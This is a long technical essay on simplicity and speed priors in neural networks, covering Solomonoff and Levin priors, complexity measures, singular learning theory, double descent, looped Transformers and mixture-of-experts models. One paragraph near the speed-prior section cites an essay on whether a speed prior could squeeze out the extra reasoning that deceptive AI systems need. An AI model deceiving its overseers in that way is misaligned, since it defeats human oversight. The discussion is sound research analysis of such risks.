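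The Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 as a universal method of prediction, turns program length into probability. A program of L bits gets the weight 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight, as each fixed bit did in the toy network. Running time plays no part, which makes this the standard example of a simplicity prior. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains its appeal through a closely related construction, a weighted mixture of predictors:

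ξ(x) = Σ w(i) μᵢ(x)

Here x is a sequence of bits, each μᵢ is a computable probability distribution over such sequences, and the weights w(i) are positive and add up to at most 1. The mixture gives each sequence at least w(i) times the probability that μᵢ gives it, so its total logarithmic loss exceeds that of μᵢ by at most −log w(i), however long the sequence. If we don't know in advance which predictor is best, and the best one has weight 2⁻²⁰, using the mixture instead adds at most 20 bits to the total loss.

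This guarantee holds for any choice of positive weights. Giving short programs larger weights improves their bound, but the theorem gives no reason to favour them, so it does not justify Occam's razor. Sterkenburg also explains why no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Given any such predictor, one can build a computable sequence that it never converges on by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. Leonid Levin's rigorous version of Solomonoff's idea therefore uses probabilities that a program can approach from below but cannot in general compute. A neural network is a computable predictor, so it could only approximate the Solomonoff prior.

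*K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*, an online essay, argues that a function can be simple because many programs compute it, not only because one of them is short. One can measure this by adding up 2⁻ᴸ over all the programs that compute the function, where L is a program's length in bits, and taking minus the base-2 logarithm of the total. A function with a single program of 10 bits scores 10. A function with sixteen programs of 12 bits scores 8, so it is simpler by this measure even though its shortest program is longer. Hubinger's count of the bit strings that implement an algorithm uses the same idea.

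### The same function from different programs

A function is a pairing of inputs with outputs, and a program is a procedure for producing that pairing. For example, a 100-entry table and a general rule for addition can both add two single digits. On those inputs they compute the same function, so its Kolmogorov complexity is the same whichever program a machine runs. The table is longer, but the rule may take more steps.

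Test error depends only on the function a network computes, because two networks with identical outputs make identical mistakes. Training, however, acts on a particular implementation of that function, and two parameter settings that compute the same function can respond differently to the next step of gradient descent. The first premise of the argument from size, that larger networks can carry out more algorithms, is about programs, while its last, that simpler fits predict better, is about functions. A network could hold a long, redundant program for a function that also has a very short one, and one could then infer little about the function's complexity from the network's parameter count.

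### Measures based on outputs

Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, so experimenters often use Lempel–Ziv complexity instead, a relative of the method behind ZIP files. A network with seven yes/no inputs and one yes/no output has 128 possible input combinations, so listing its outputs in a fixed order gives a 128-bit string. The procedure reads this string from the left and starts a new "word" whenever it can no longer copy the next stretch from earlier in the string. It then does the same from the right. The complexity is the average number of words in the two directions multiplied by log₂(128), which is 7. The alternating string 0101… has three words in each direction (0, then 1, then a copy of the pattern to the end), so its complexity is 21 bits. An irregular string has many more words and therefore a higher complexity.

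Lempel–Ziv complexity detects repetition but not every kind of short description. A short program can generate the binary digits of π, but they contain almost no repetition that the method can use to shorten them. The method also requires a list of all the inputs or a chosen sample of them, and a full list is infeasible for photographs.

For image networks, researchers usually measure smoothness instead, meaning how little the output changes when the input changes slightly. The answer depends on which inputs they examine. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, give the example of x³ sin(x), which looks more complicated than x. Between −0.01 and 0.01, however, it is almost indistinguishable from zero. They therefore measured sensitivity near real images, using the Jacobian J, a table of derivatives whose entry Jᵢⱼ shows how fast the probability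 of class i changes with pixel j. Its size is the Jacobian norm:

‖J‖ = √(Σ Jᵢⱼ²)

If we add independent random noise with a small variance ε to every pixel, the expected squared change in the output is about ε‖J‖². The Jacobian norm ‖J‖ therefore measures the average response to small random changes, while the Lipschitz constant measures the worst case, which is the largest possible ratio of output change to input change.

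Being smooth is different from having a short description. The square wave has a short description but is not smooth. The average of 100 different wiggly functions may be smoother than any one of them, but a program for the average may have to describe all 100. So a network that gets smoother as it grows has not necessarily found a shorter algorithm.

### Measures based on parameters

The sum of squared parameters is easy to calculate, but it can differ between parameter settings that compute the same function. For example, suppose a unit that replaces negative sums with zero has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1. Raising the incoming weight to 10 and lowering the outgoing weight to 0.1 leaves the function unchanged but raises the sum of squares from 2 to 100.01. Using the smallest sum over all settings that compute the function removes this ambiguity, but that minimum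 is hard to find in a deep network.

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how much room there is around a setting. It starts from what AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), an interview with a mathematician who works on the theory, calls degeneracy: different parameter settings can give the same model. Suppose a setting is optimal, and consider the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the optimum, where the loss is an average over the whole data distribution. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly like

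V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

up to a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and a lower value means more room. If the loss grows as w² when one parameter moves a distance w from its best value, that parameter adds ½ to λ. If the loss grows as w⁴, it adds ¼, and if the parameter has no effect, it adds nothing. For ordinary statistical models λ is half the number of parameters, but for neural networks it is usually lower and depends on the data.

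Among regions that fit equally well, Bayesian learning gives more weight to those with a lower λ. With n examples, a region's weight is roughly proportional to n^(−λ), so lowering λ by ½ multiplies the weight by about √n, or about 224 for 50,000 examples.

*Simple versus Short* (Murfet, 2024) constructs a case in which λ is not a description length, even though unused parameters need no description. The models are programs for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that runs whatever code is written on its tape. The machine misreads each symbol of the code with some small probability, and these probabilities are the parameters. Raising them above zero reveals how the program uses each symbol. Misreading an irrelevant symbol does no harm, while misreading a symbol that the program directly relies on causes errors in proportion to the misreading rate.

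Some programs tolerate misreadings, for instance by running the calculation three times and taking a majority vote. If misreading a symbol spoils only the run in which it happens, a misreading rate of h produces wrong answers at a rate of 3h² − 2h³, or about 0.03% when h = 1%. The loss is flatter around such a program, so λ is lower. Of two programs with the same length and accuracy, the Bayesian learner therefore gives more weight to the one that corrects errors. Voting also takes extra running time, so λ can be lower for a slower program for a reason unrelated to its length.

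Murfet points out that nobody knows whether neural network training has this preference. He suggests looking at "backup heads", components of a Transformer that take over when another component fails.

### The dispute over singular learning theory

Critics of singular learning theory object that a low λ need not go with a simple function. A model with a single parameter w, drawn at random between 0 and 1, is enough to show the problem:

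f(x) = (1 − w³)x⁴

At w = 0 this is the curve x⁴, and at w = 1 it is a flat line at zero. A small change in w alters the function much less near 0 than near 1. With squared error as the loss, λ is 1/6 at the curve and 1/2 at the line. Suppose the only training example has input 0 and answer 0, so that every value of w fits. About 21.5% of the values give a function within 1% of the full curve, and only 0.33% give one that close to the flat line. The learner is therefore about 64 times as likely to end up near the curve as near the line, even though most people would call the line simpler.

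Critics object that generalisation from little data depends on the prior and on the parameter-function map, which assigns a function to each parameter setting. The theory's main theorems hold for almost any choice of either, so they cannot explain why neural networks in particular generalise well. The critics add that these theorems concern the limit of unlimited data, where classical theory already predicts good generalisation.

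Defenders answer that λ was never meant to equal Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how much information it takes to specify a program from nothing. λ reflects how much more information it takes to refine a nearly correct setting as more examples arrive. They also consider such examples artificial. In a real network, they say, degeneracy varies between parameter settings and tends to accompany simpler functions. Suppose a network with four hidden units is learning from data generated by a network with three. It can switch off its spare unit in several ways, such as setting the unit's incoming weights or its outgoing weights to zero. If the data required all four units, it would have no such freedom. In this example, a low λ does go with a function that a smaller network could compute.

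Critics reply that this helps only if the functions that occur in the world are ones that small networks can compute, which is close to what the theory had to explain. They are right that λ is not a complete explanation, because λ alone cannot distinguish a well-designed parameterisation from a bad one. As the defenders' example shows, the explanation also needs evidence that real architectures devote more of their parameter space to simple functions. Premise 3 of the argument from size also may not hold for λ, because the same function can have different learning coefficients in networks of different widths.

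### Two hard cases

A function can have a short program and a smooth graph and still be impossible for any feasible network to compute, however wide. One example is the function that adds the Busy Beaver number BB(9) to its input. BB(9) is the largest number of steps that any nine-state Turing machine started on a blank tape can take and still stop. The program is short because it only has to contain the right nine-state machine, run it, count the steps and add the count to the input. The graph is smooth because raising the input by 1 raises the output by 1. But BB(9) has far more digits than the universe has atoms, so no feasible network could output the sum. Larger networks gain only those short programs that run in a feasible number of steps.

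A lookup table, by contrast, is long but fast. A table of random labels for the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 needs about 166,000 bits (50,000 × log₂10), and no program can be much shorter for typical random labels. If the labels follow a rule, a table that covers all the inputs computes the same function as the rule, so measures based on outputs cannot distinguish the two.

| Measure | What it describes | Adding BB(9) | A complete table compared with a rule for the same function |
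|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | the function | very simple | same value |
| Lempel–Ziv complexity | outputs on a finite list of inputs | outputs too long to write down | same value |
| Sensitivity to input | the function near chosen inputs | as simple as adding 3 | same value |
| Sum of squared parameters | one parameter setting | no feasible network | can differ |
| Learning coefficient | a setting and its surroundings, for given data | no feasible network | can differ |

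### Sensitivity and decision regions against size

Novak and colleagues compared thousands of fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. They varied the width (up to about 65,000 units per layer), depth (up to 65 layers), optimiser, learning rate, batch size and starting weights. On CIFAR-10 they kept the 2,160 networks that had fitted every training example. Of these, the network with the most parameters generalised best, and it had around 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. Networks with a lower Jacobian norm tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. The same relation held on the other three image datasets.

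Each paired comparison changed only one part of the training. Using true labels instead of random ones, adding data augmentation, and training on small batches instead of the full dataset each reduced both the gap and the norm.

This is good evidence that networks which generalise well are less sensitive near real images. It is weaker evidence about the effect of size, because the main comparison also varies many other settings. Novak and colleagues also tried counting linear regions, the pieces of input space within which a network acts as a linear function. They estimated the count from the number of times units switch on or off along a path near the data. This measure did not work for comparing networks of different sizes, because a network with more units has more switches and so can look more complicated even when it generalises better.

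The choice of Jacobian was not independent of test results either. The published measure uses class probabilities, but Novak and colleagues had also tried the raw scores from which a network calculates them, and found the scores less predictive of test performance. The difference matters because probabilities respond less to changes in the raw scores when a network is confident. With two classes, the slope of the probability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. A network that becomes more confident can therefore have a Jacobian norm about 250 times lower even though its raw scores are no smoother.

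Studies of double descent isolate the effect of size better. *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) examined decision regions, the connected areas of input space in which a network predicts a single class. Very narrow and very wide networks had relatively few regions, while networks of intermediate width, near the interpolation threshold, had many.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024), in *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, repeated the measurement on convolutional networks with four layers of k, 2k, 4k and 8k filters. They varied k from 4 to 64 and trained three networks of each width, both on the original CIFAR-10 data and on a copy with 10% of the training labels wrong. To measure fragmentation, they took the plane through three training images of the same class in image space and recorded the network's predicted class at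 2,500 points. The score is the number of separate regions of a single predicted class, averaged over 500 planes.

Fragmentation closely followed test error, peaking near the threshold and falling as the networks widened further. The peak was more pronounced when some labels were wrong. The wide networks still fitted the same training images, including those with wrong labels, but their predictions changed class less often between them. Mouton and colleagues found the same pattern in the networks' hidden layers, and they ruled out growing weights as a trivial cause of the fragmentation.

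The useful comparison is between networks that fit the training data exactly, and among these the wider ones were simpler by this measure. Bigger networks are not always simpler, because very narrow networks also have few regions, although they do not fit the data. Fragmentation was also very low before training began, so a network can have few regions without having learned anything.

Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, found a compatible result: their empirical estimate of the Lipschitz constant followed test error through double descent, rather than rising or falling steadily. They linked the constant to the curvature of the loss and to the parameters' distance from their starting values. Mouton and colleagues also cite earlier work by Gamba and others, in which a measure of local non-linearity was highest at the threshold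 and fell as networks grew beyond it.

Agreement between these studies does not show that smoothness is an independent cause of low test error. Fragmentation drew attention partly because it followed the double descent curve, so its success on that curve is unsurprising. A fairer test is the Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning benchmark, a collection of trained image networks that reserves some tasks for a final evaluation. It scores a measure by how much information it gives about the generalisation gap once the training settings are known. Mouton and colleagues obtained an average score of 17.01 for the count of regions across the four reserved tasks, but only 2.53 on one of them. A variant based on the area of the plane assigned to other classes averaged 25.94, close to the 27.26 of the best existing measure. Fragmentation therefore has some predictive value outside the experiments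 that first drew attention to it, but the plain count is not a particularly strong predictor.

### Polynomial and frequency measures

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, measure how much a network's output bends on the way from one example to another. They mix two inputs in gradually changing proportions, record the output, and fit it with a sum of standard polynomials of increasing degree k, each with a coefficient cₖ. The effective degree is

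ED = Σ |cₖ| · k

averaged over many pairs. An output with coefficients 3, 2 and 0.5 on degrees 0, 1 and 4 has an effective degree of 4. Doubling the output doubles this value, so they also use a normalised version that divides by Σ|cₖ|, which gives about 0.73 here.

Zhang, Li and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of training settings and three random starts for each. Networks with a lower effective degree tended to have a smaller generalisation gap, and this correlation was stronger than those for the rival measures they tested. Networks with larger parameters also tended to have smaller gaps, the opposite of what we would expect if a small parameter norm indicated useful simplicity. However, they chose their formula for effective degree because it performed best among the variants they compared. For every measure, including the rivals, they also reported only the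 best correlation among its versions. All the networks had the same architecture, so the results support a link between this kind of simplicity and generalisation but don't show the effect of network size.

A measure based on frequency gives a less favourable result for larger networks. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) argues that sensitivity alone cannot distinguish a complicated function from a simple one whose outputs are large. The paper splits images into low frequencies, which carry gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies, which carry fine detail. It then divides a network's sensitivity to low frequencies by its sensitivity to high ones, so a higher ratio means a simpler function. To check the measure, the researchers artificially smoothed the networks and observed whether the ratio rose. This guards against circularity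 better than choosing a measure by its correlation with test error.

The networks were image encoders from CLIP, a system that learns to match pictures with captions, which Chang and colleagues then trained further on image classification. Before smoothing, the ratio was 1.59 for the 50-layer ResNet and 0.57 for the 101-layer one, so the deeper network was more complicated. A Transformer for images had a ratio of 3.18. Two ResNets are too few to establish a trend, and the comparison does not control for how well each network fits the training data. Still, the result is a reason for caution about extending the findings on width to depth or to large pretrained models.

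### Evidence on description length

The measurements that fall with width concern smoothness and decision regions, but the argument from size is about algorithms with short descriptions, for which there is less evidence. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* reports that, past the threshold, larger models are more compressible. This is more relevant than smoothness, because a compressed file gives an upper bound on the length of a program for the trained network. But a smaller upper bound for the larger network does not prove that its shortest program is shorter, since the compression method may work better on wide networks.

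*Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* measures the complexity of a model class by its minimax batch regret. This is the number of extra bits that the best possible predictor needs, in the worst case, to encode the next example because it does not know which member of the class produced the data. Adding members to the class cannot reduce this number, so by this measure a class of larger networks is at least as complex as the smaller class it contains. If larger trained networks are simpler, the simplicity must therefore come from the particular function that training selects. Measurements so far support the view that this function becomes simpler, in the sense of smoother, as networks get wider past the interpolation threshold.

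## What a speed prior is, and whether size relaxes it

Smoothness, decision regions and compressed size don't measure how much computation a network's algorithm needs. The argument from size depends on this, because larger networks have room for more computation, which should make simpler algorithms available to them. Hubinger described this as a speed prior that matters less as networks grow. Speed priors have exact definitions for abstract programs, but it is not obvious that training a network involves anything like them.

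### Charging for running time

The Solomonoff prior weights programs by length alone, so it gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) proposed an alternative that takes running time into account. He assumed that a machine with limited resources generated the data we observe, so data that take very long to compute should be rare (Schmidhuber, 2003, *The New AI*). He made this precise by postulating that the total probability of everything that no program can compute within t steps is at most inversely proportional to t.

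His speed prior is the probability that a coin-tossing machine prints the data. The machine generates its program as it runs, starting with an allowance of one step. When it has used up the allowance, it tosses a coin. Heads doubles the allowance and tails ends the run. Whenever it needs another program bit, it tosses a coin to set the bit and halves the allowance. Doubling the running time therefore takes one favourable toss, while each extra program bit takes two, one to get the right value and one to restore the halved allowance. A program of L bits that runs for T steps contributes roughly 2^(−2L) / T to the prior.

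Leonid Levin's measure, usually written Kt, is older and simpler:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of L + log₂ T over all programs that print x

In Levin's measure, doubling a program's running time adds as much as one extra bit of length. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) turned this measure into a second speed prior, in which a program of length L and running time T contributes 2^(−L) / T.

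Suppose two programs print the same data. One is 20 bits long and takes 2³⁰ steps (about a billion), and the other is 40 bits long and takes 32 steps. In the table below, the program with the lower score gets more weight, by a factor of two for each bit of difference.

| Weighting | Score | Short, slow program | Long, fast program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity prior | L | 20 | 40 | short program ahead by 1,048,576 to 1 |
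| Levin's measure | L + log₂ T | 50 | 45 | fast program ahead by 32 to 1 |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 2L + log₂ T | 70 | 85 | short program ahead by 32,768 to 1 |

The two speed priors can disagree about which program is better. Under Levin's measure, halving the running time makes up for one extra bit of program length, but under Schmidhuber's prior the time has to fall to a quarter. Both penalise running time mildly, since going from one billion steps to two billion adds only one bit to either penalty. In an argument about networks, "the speed prior" could mean either of these or something much harsher.

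### How well speed priors predict

Filan and colleagues proved the first guarantees for prediction with speed priors. They considered a predictor that sees a sequence one symbol at a time and suffers a loss between 0 and 1 on each guess. They compared it with an ideal predictor that knows the probability distribution behind the sequence. If the ideal predictor's expected loss over n symbols is Lₙ, a predictor that uses the Levin-style prior loses at most

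2Dₙ + 2√(LₙDₙ)

more than that, where Dₙ grows no faster than the logarithm of n. The theorem applies when one can estimate the distribution in polynomial time, which means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. If the sequence follows a deterministic rule of this kind, the ideal predictor loses nothing, and the number of mistakes grows at most logarithmically.

The logarithm comes from the penalty for running time. Under Levin's measure, a rule of length L that needs n³ steps for the first n symbols has a complexity of L + 3 log₂ n bits. For a million symbols, the penalty is about 60 bits. The guarantee for the Solomonoff prior has no such term, but 60 bits is small over a million symbols.

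Filan and colleagues proved the logarithmic bound for Schmidhuber's own prior only when the sequence is deterministic. The question is open for sequences with a random element, though they suspect the bound does not hold. Their proof fails there because the prior penalises program length twice, which squares the probability that the true distribution gives the data. For fair coin tosses, the resulting bound grows in proportion to n, which makes it useless because the loss over n guesses can never exceed n.

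They also proved that no polynomial-time method can closely approximate either prior. If one could, we could build a sequence in which each bit is the one to which the approximation gives the lower probability. This sequence would take only polynomial time to compute, so by the theorem the predictor should make few mistakes on it, yet it would get every bit wrong. The best methods they found take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for the Levin-style one. So no practical network could calculate a speed prior. At most, training might favour algorithms roughly as a speed prior does.

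### A ceiling and a penalty

A network's depth limits how many steps it can carry out one after another. A rule that needs 40 layers' worth of sequential steps is outside a 20-layer network's search space, however short the rule is. A speed prior makes algorithms less likely the slower they are, but excludes none of them. Hubinger's comment combined the two. He said that enlarging a network expands the search space, which is a claim about the depth limit, and concluded that speed matters less relative to simplicity, which sounds like a claim about the speed prior.

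Adding layers clearly raises the limit on how many sequential steps an algorithm can take. It is less clear whether slower algorithms within that limit are penalised at all, because an ordinary network spends the same computation on every input. Each weight does its multiplication whether or not the result matters. If an algorithm computes its answer in the first five of 20 layers, the other 15 still run and have to pass the answer along. The loss function does not reward finishing early, so it does not directly push gradient descent towards fast algorithms.

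A penalty could still arise indirectly if algorithms that need more computation take up more of the network. In the toy network made of bits, a step that runs several times needs a separate copy for each run. A 10-bit step that runs 64 times therefore fixes 640 bits, whereas Levin's measure would count only 16 (10 for the step and 6 for the running time). This penalty is far heavier than any speed prior imposes. By this count, a larger network can fit algorithms that need more computation, but the penalty does not shrink, because the ratio between two algorithms that both fit is the same at any size.

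Size matters more when patterns compete for units. Real data contain many patterns, and a network has to fit them all with the same units. Suppose there are ten patterns, each with a proper rule that takes 25 units and a rough shortcut that takes five and gets most examples right. A network with 100 units has room for at most two of the rules alongside eight shortcuts, while one with 250 units has room for all ten rules. The larger network therefore doesn't have to use shortcuts for some patterns to make room for the rules for others. This acts like a penalty on computation that fades with size, and is probably the best argument for Hubinger's wording.

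However, the small network in this example has not fitted its training data, so the example supports the joint-scaling claim more than the claim about networks that all fit the same data exactly. Also, the number of units measures total work, not running time, so a broad algorithm that does everything in one layer counts as doing the same amount of work as a narrow one that spreads the same number of units over many layers.

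An online essay, *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, discusses a similar idea about deceptive AI systems, which have to do extra reasoning that a strong enough speed prior might "squeeze out". It also gives the rebuttal that, with enough tasks and a large enough model, the fast systems that training selects may themselves be good at finding simple solutions, which would turn the preference for speed back into a preference for simplicity.

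### Running time and training time

A speed prior concerns how long an algorithm takes to run once a network has learned it. This is easy to confuse with the number of training steps needed to learn the algorithm, because in some search methods one determines the other.

The method behind Schmidhuber's prior, for example, runs programs in phases. In phase i, it gives each program of L bits (up to L = i) a budget of 2^(i−L) steps. A program therefore first finishes in the phase equal to its score under Levin's measure, rounded up, so its length and running time together determine how long the search takes to find it. Completing the first k phases takes about (k − 1) × 2^(k+1) steps in total. The search finds the fast program in the table above, which has a score of 45, within about 3 × 10¹⁵ steps, and the slow one, which has a score of 50, within about 10¹⁷.

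Gradient descent has no such formula. A network may need to train for a very long time to find an algorithm that runs in a couple of layers, as happens when a network memorises its examples and generalises only much later. Early stopping limits training time but does not change how much computation the finished network uses on each input. Hubinger's argument concerns running time, so evidence that some patterns take long to learn does not directly support or undermine it.

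### The parity of 20 bits

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. There are several very different ways to compute it for 20 bits.

A complete lookup table has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries.

A network with one hidden layer can check whether a 20-bit input has an odd number of 1s using 20 threshold units, which output 1 if their weighted sum reaches a set level and 0 otherwise. All the incoming weights are 1. The first unit switches on if the input contains at least one 1, the second if it contains at least two, and so on. The output adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones. If the input has thirteen 1s, the first 13 units are on, and the output is 7 − 6 = 1. This takes 400 incoming weights, 20 thresholds and 20 outgoing weights, or 440 values in total.

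A deeper network can combine the bits in pairs. Computing the parity of two bits needs only eight values and two threshold units, one that turns on when at least one bit is 1 and one that turns on when both are. Repeating this on the results reduces 20 bits to 10, then 5, 3, 2 and 1. This takes 19 pairings in five rounds, and 152 values if each pairing has its own, not counting the connections that carry an unpaired bit to the next round.

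Finally, a loop can store a single bit and update it with each new input. It needs the same eight values, but it uses them 20 times in a row.

| Method | Values to set | Rounds in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1,048,576 | 1 |
| One hidden layer of 20 units | 440 | 1 |
| Pairing, with separate weights | 152 | 5 |
| One-bit loop | 8 | 20 |

A wide enough network can replace the loop's 20 successive steps with 20 units working in parallel, so even a shallow network does not need the table here. Depth lets a network reuse intermediate results, which cuts the number of values by about two-thirds. But only a network that shares weights between rounds gets the shortest description.

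How much width helps depends on what each unit can compute. Suppose each hidden unit could only check whether certain bits have certain values, and the network output 1 if any check succeeded. A check that ignored one of the 20 bits would succeed for two inputs that differ only in that bit, one of which has even parity. Every check must therefore specify all 20 bits, so the layer needs one unit for each of the 524,288 inputs with odd parity, which makes it practically the same as the lookup table.

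*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result about loops. A one-layer Transformer can combine n elements of a mathematical group by running its layer a number of times proportional to log n. Parity is the simplest case of this problem. The growth matches that of the pairing method, which needs about log₂ n rounds.

A larger network may have these solutions in its search space, as premise 1 holds, but training may still not find any of them. Gradient descent often fails to learn parity, particularly the parity of an unknown subset of the bits. There are 1,048,576 possible subsets, and the parities of any two different ones agree on exactly half of all inputs, so no single function can resemble many of them. If we write parities as +1 and −1 and the network's output stays between those values, its squared correlations with all the subset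 parities add up to at most 1. The typical correlation is then no more than about 1/1,024. The gradient depends on correlations like these, so it is nearly the same whichever subset is the right one, and chance variation in the training examples easily hides the difference.

### More computation with the same parameters

Adding ordinary layers to a network increases both its parameters and its computation. A looped network runs the same block of layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. Saunshi and colleagues compared three designs: a block of layers that runs once, the same block run in a loop, and a network with a separate block in place of each run of the loop.

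On artificial tasks, nearly all the benefit of adding layers came from the extra computation. A network with one layer got 0.0% of the answers right when adding 32 three-digit numbers. The same layer run 12 times got 99.6%, and 12 separate layers, with 12 times the parameters, got 100%. On a task that involved following a chain of 32 links back through a sequence of letters, one layer scored 49.0%, the same layer run six times scored 99.5%, and six separate layers scored 99.6%. On arithmetic puzzles in which each quantity depends on others, a single layer scored 24.5% with one run, 52.3% with two, 69.9% with four and 73.2% with eight, the same score as eight separate layers.

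Saunshi and colleagues then trained language models on 250 billion tokens (words or word fragments). The largest model in the main comparison had 24 layers and about a billion parameters. In the results below, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and the other rows are average scores.

| Test | 4 layers, run once | 4 layers, run six times | 24 separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
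| Perplexity (lower is better) | 10.12 | 8.79 | 7.40 |
| Factual questions from memory | 1.8 | 6.7 | 11.2 |
| Questions about a given passage | 13.8 | 26.2 | 33.9 |
| Maths word problems | 9.7 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| Simple reasoning tasks | 19.4 | 56.9 | 47.5 |

Looping closed about half of the gap to the 24-layer model on questions answered from memory and about three-quarters of it on maths problems. On simple reasoning tasks, such as finding a variable's value from a chain of assignments, the looped model did better than the 24-layer model even though it stored only a sixth as many layers. Memorisation seems to depend mainly on parameters, and these forms of reasoning more on computation.

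A further experiment seems to count against premise 2, which says that training selects by simplicity. Saunshi and colleagues trained the 24-layer model again with an extra term in the loss that pushed successive blocks of four layers to have similar weights. Perplexity hardly changed (7.38 against 7.40), but the score on maths problems rose from 29.3 to 36.4 and the score on simple reasoning from 47.5 to 57.2. Ordinary training could have found these weights, since they lie in the same search space, but it settled on others. The new weights fit the data about equally well, and six similar blocks should have a shorter description than six unrelated ones, so ordinary training seems to have missed a simpler solution that generalised better. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the blocks were similar rather than identical and the remaining differences could take many bits to describe. A weaker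 version of the term also lowered the score on simple reasoning, to 42.5.

A language model can also get past the ceiling without adding parameters by writing out its intermediate steps, because it runs all of its layers again for each token. Saunshi and colleagues proved that a looped model can reproduce T such steps with T runs of its block.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, put a number on the trade between computation and parameters. All their main models ran 20 layers per token. The first two and last two were always separate. The 16 in the middle were either all separate, or eight layers run twice, four run four times, or two run eight times. From 116 training runs, Schwethelm and colleagues fitted the formula

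loss = E + A(N₁ + r^φ N₂)^(−α) + B D^(−β)

where N₁ is the number of parameters that the model uses once per token, N₂ the number in the looped block, r the number of runs and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants to fit. The interesting one is φ. If it were 1, running a block again would be as good as adding a new block, and if it were 0, running it again would be useless. They found 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. Four runs of a block are therefore worth about 4^0.46 ≈ 1.9 separate blocks. In their example, a looped model with 410 million parameters performs like an ordinary one with 580 million, but costs as much to train as an ordinary one with a billion.

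So extra computation and extra parameters each lower the loss when the other is held fixed. The exponent φ also depends on how well training uses the loop. In one variant, Schwethelm and colleagues computed gradients through only the later half of the runs. The models could carry out the same algorithms as before, but φ fell from 0.45 to 0.38 (both figures are from the four smaller compute budgets). A different way of passing information from one run to the next raised φ to 0.65. The limit on computation was the same in each case, so these changes must come from the algorithms training found within it or, for the new connections, from a better design of the loop.

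On factual recall, the models with separate layers did best at every compute budget. On maths problems and simple reasoning, Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models, so they did not reproduce the looped models' earlier advantage on simple reasoning. Most of their models were smaller than those of Saunshi and colleagues, and all of them trained on less text. Saunshi and colleagues' 24-layer model took roughly 1.5 × 10²¹ operations to train, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token, while the largest runs in the 2026 study took about 4 × 10²⁰ and most took far fewer. The two studies also used different training text, and Schwethelm and colleagues measured the loss on correct answers rather than the share of answers that were right. The lack of a consistent difference would fit the earlier finding if having fewer parameters does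 little harm to reasoning, but it would also appear if all the models were weak on these tests.

### More parameters with nearly the same computation

A mixture-of-experts network does the reverse of looping by adding parameters with little extra computation per token. Many of its layers contain parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing function sends each token to only a few of them. Adding experts therefore hardly changes the number of parameters active for any one token, which determines the computation. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) compared these networks with dense ones, in which every parameter is active.

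They measured memorisation with invented phone books, recording the largest book from which a network could recall at least 90% of the numbers. This size rose with the total number of parameters, even when few of them were active. A network with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense one with ten times as many. To measure reasoning, they trained networks on a million examples of finding the shortest path between two points in a graph of 50, then tested them on new examples. Adding experts helped little on this task, and accuracy rose with the number of active parameters.

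Two proofs support this division. The proof for memorisation is a counting argument. There are 2ⁿ ways to assign yes/no labels to n random inputs, and a dense network with W parameters of c bits each can compute at most 2^(cW) different functions. A dense network therefore needs at least n/c parameters to fit every labelling, and all of them are active. A mixture of experts can divide the inputs among its experts, so that only a fraction of the stored answers is active at a time. The proof for reasoning is about deciding whether two points are joined by a path of exactly two links. A one-layer network below a certain width can't always do this, no matter how many experts it has, while a dense one whose width equals the number of points can.

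The same pattern appeared in language models that Jelassi and colleagues trained on about 65 billion tokens. Scores on factual questions followed total parameters, while scores on common sense and mathematics depended more on active parameters. Except at the smallest sizes, models with experts also had a larger gap than dense models with the same total parameters between their accuracy on maths problems from the training data and on new ones, which suggests that they memorised more. But experts did not seem to damage reasoning. At equal perplexity, the two designs scored about the same on reasoning, and the models with experts scored higher on factual questions.

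### Which kinds of growth add algorithms

These comparisons support the part of premise 1 about computation. Looping let small networks run algorithms they otherwise could not, and the networks learned to use them. Adding experts also enlarges the search space, but mostly by adding room for stored answers, and it helped little on the reasoning tasks. If only parameter count mattered, adding experts should have improved reasoning more than looping did.

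The evidence is weaker for double descent, the problem the argument was meant to explain. Researchers studying it mostly made networks wider without changing their depth. The widest ResNet18 that Nakkiran and colleagues trained had as many layers as the narrowest, so it could not run a longer sequence of steps. If extra computation explains its lower test error, that computation must be parallel. This is possible in principle, as the 20 threshold units for parity show, and in the work on experts the dense networks that found shortest paths better were also wider rather than deeper. But nobody has shown that wide image networks past the interpolation threshold use algorithms that narrower ones were too small to implement. For the simplest case of double descent, the explanation looks wrong. A model with random features computes a single weighted sum of those features however many it has, and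 its test error still falls past the threshold, so it is hard to see what slow but simple algorithm the extra features make available.

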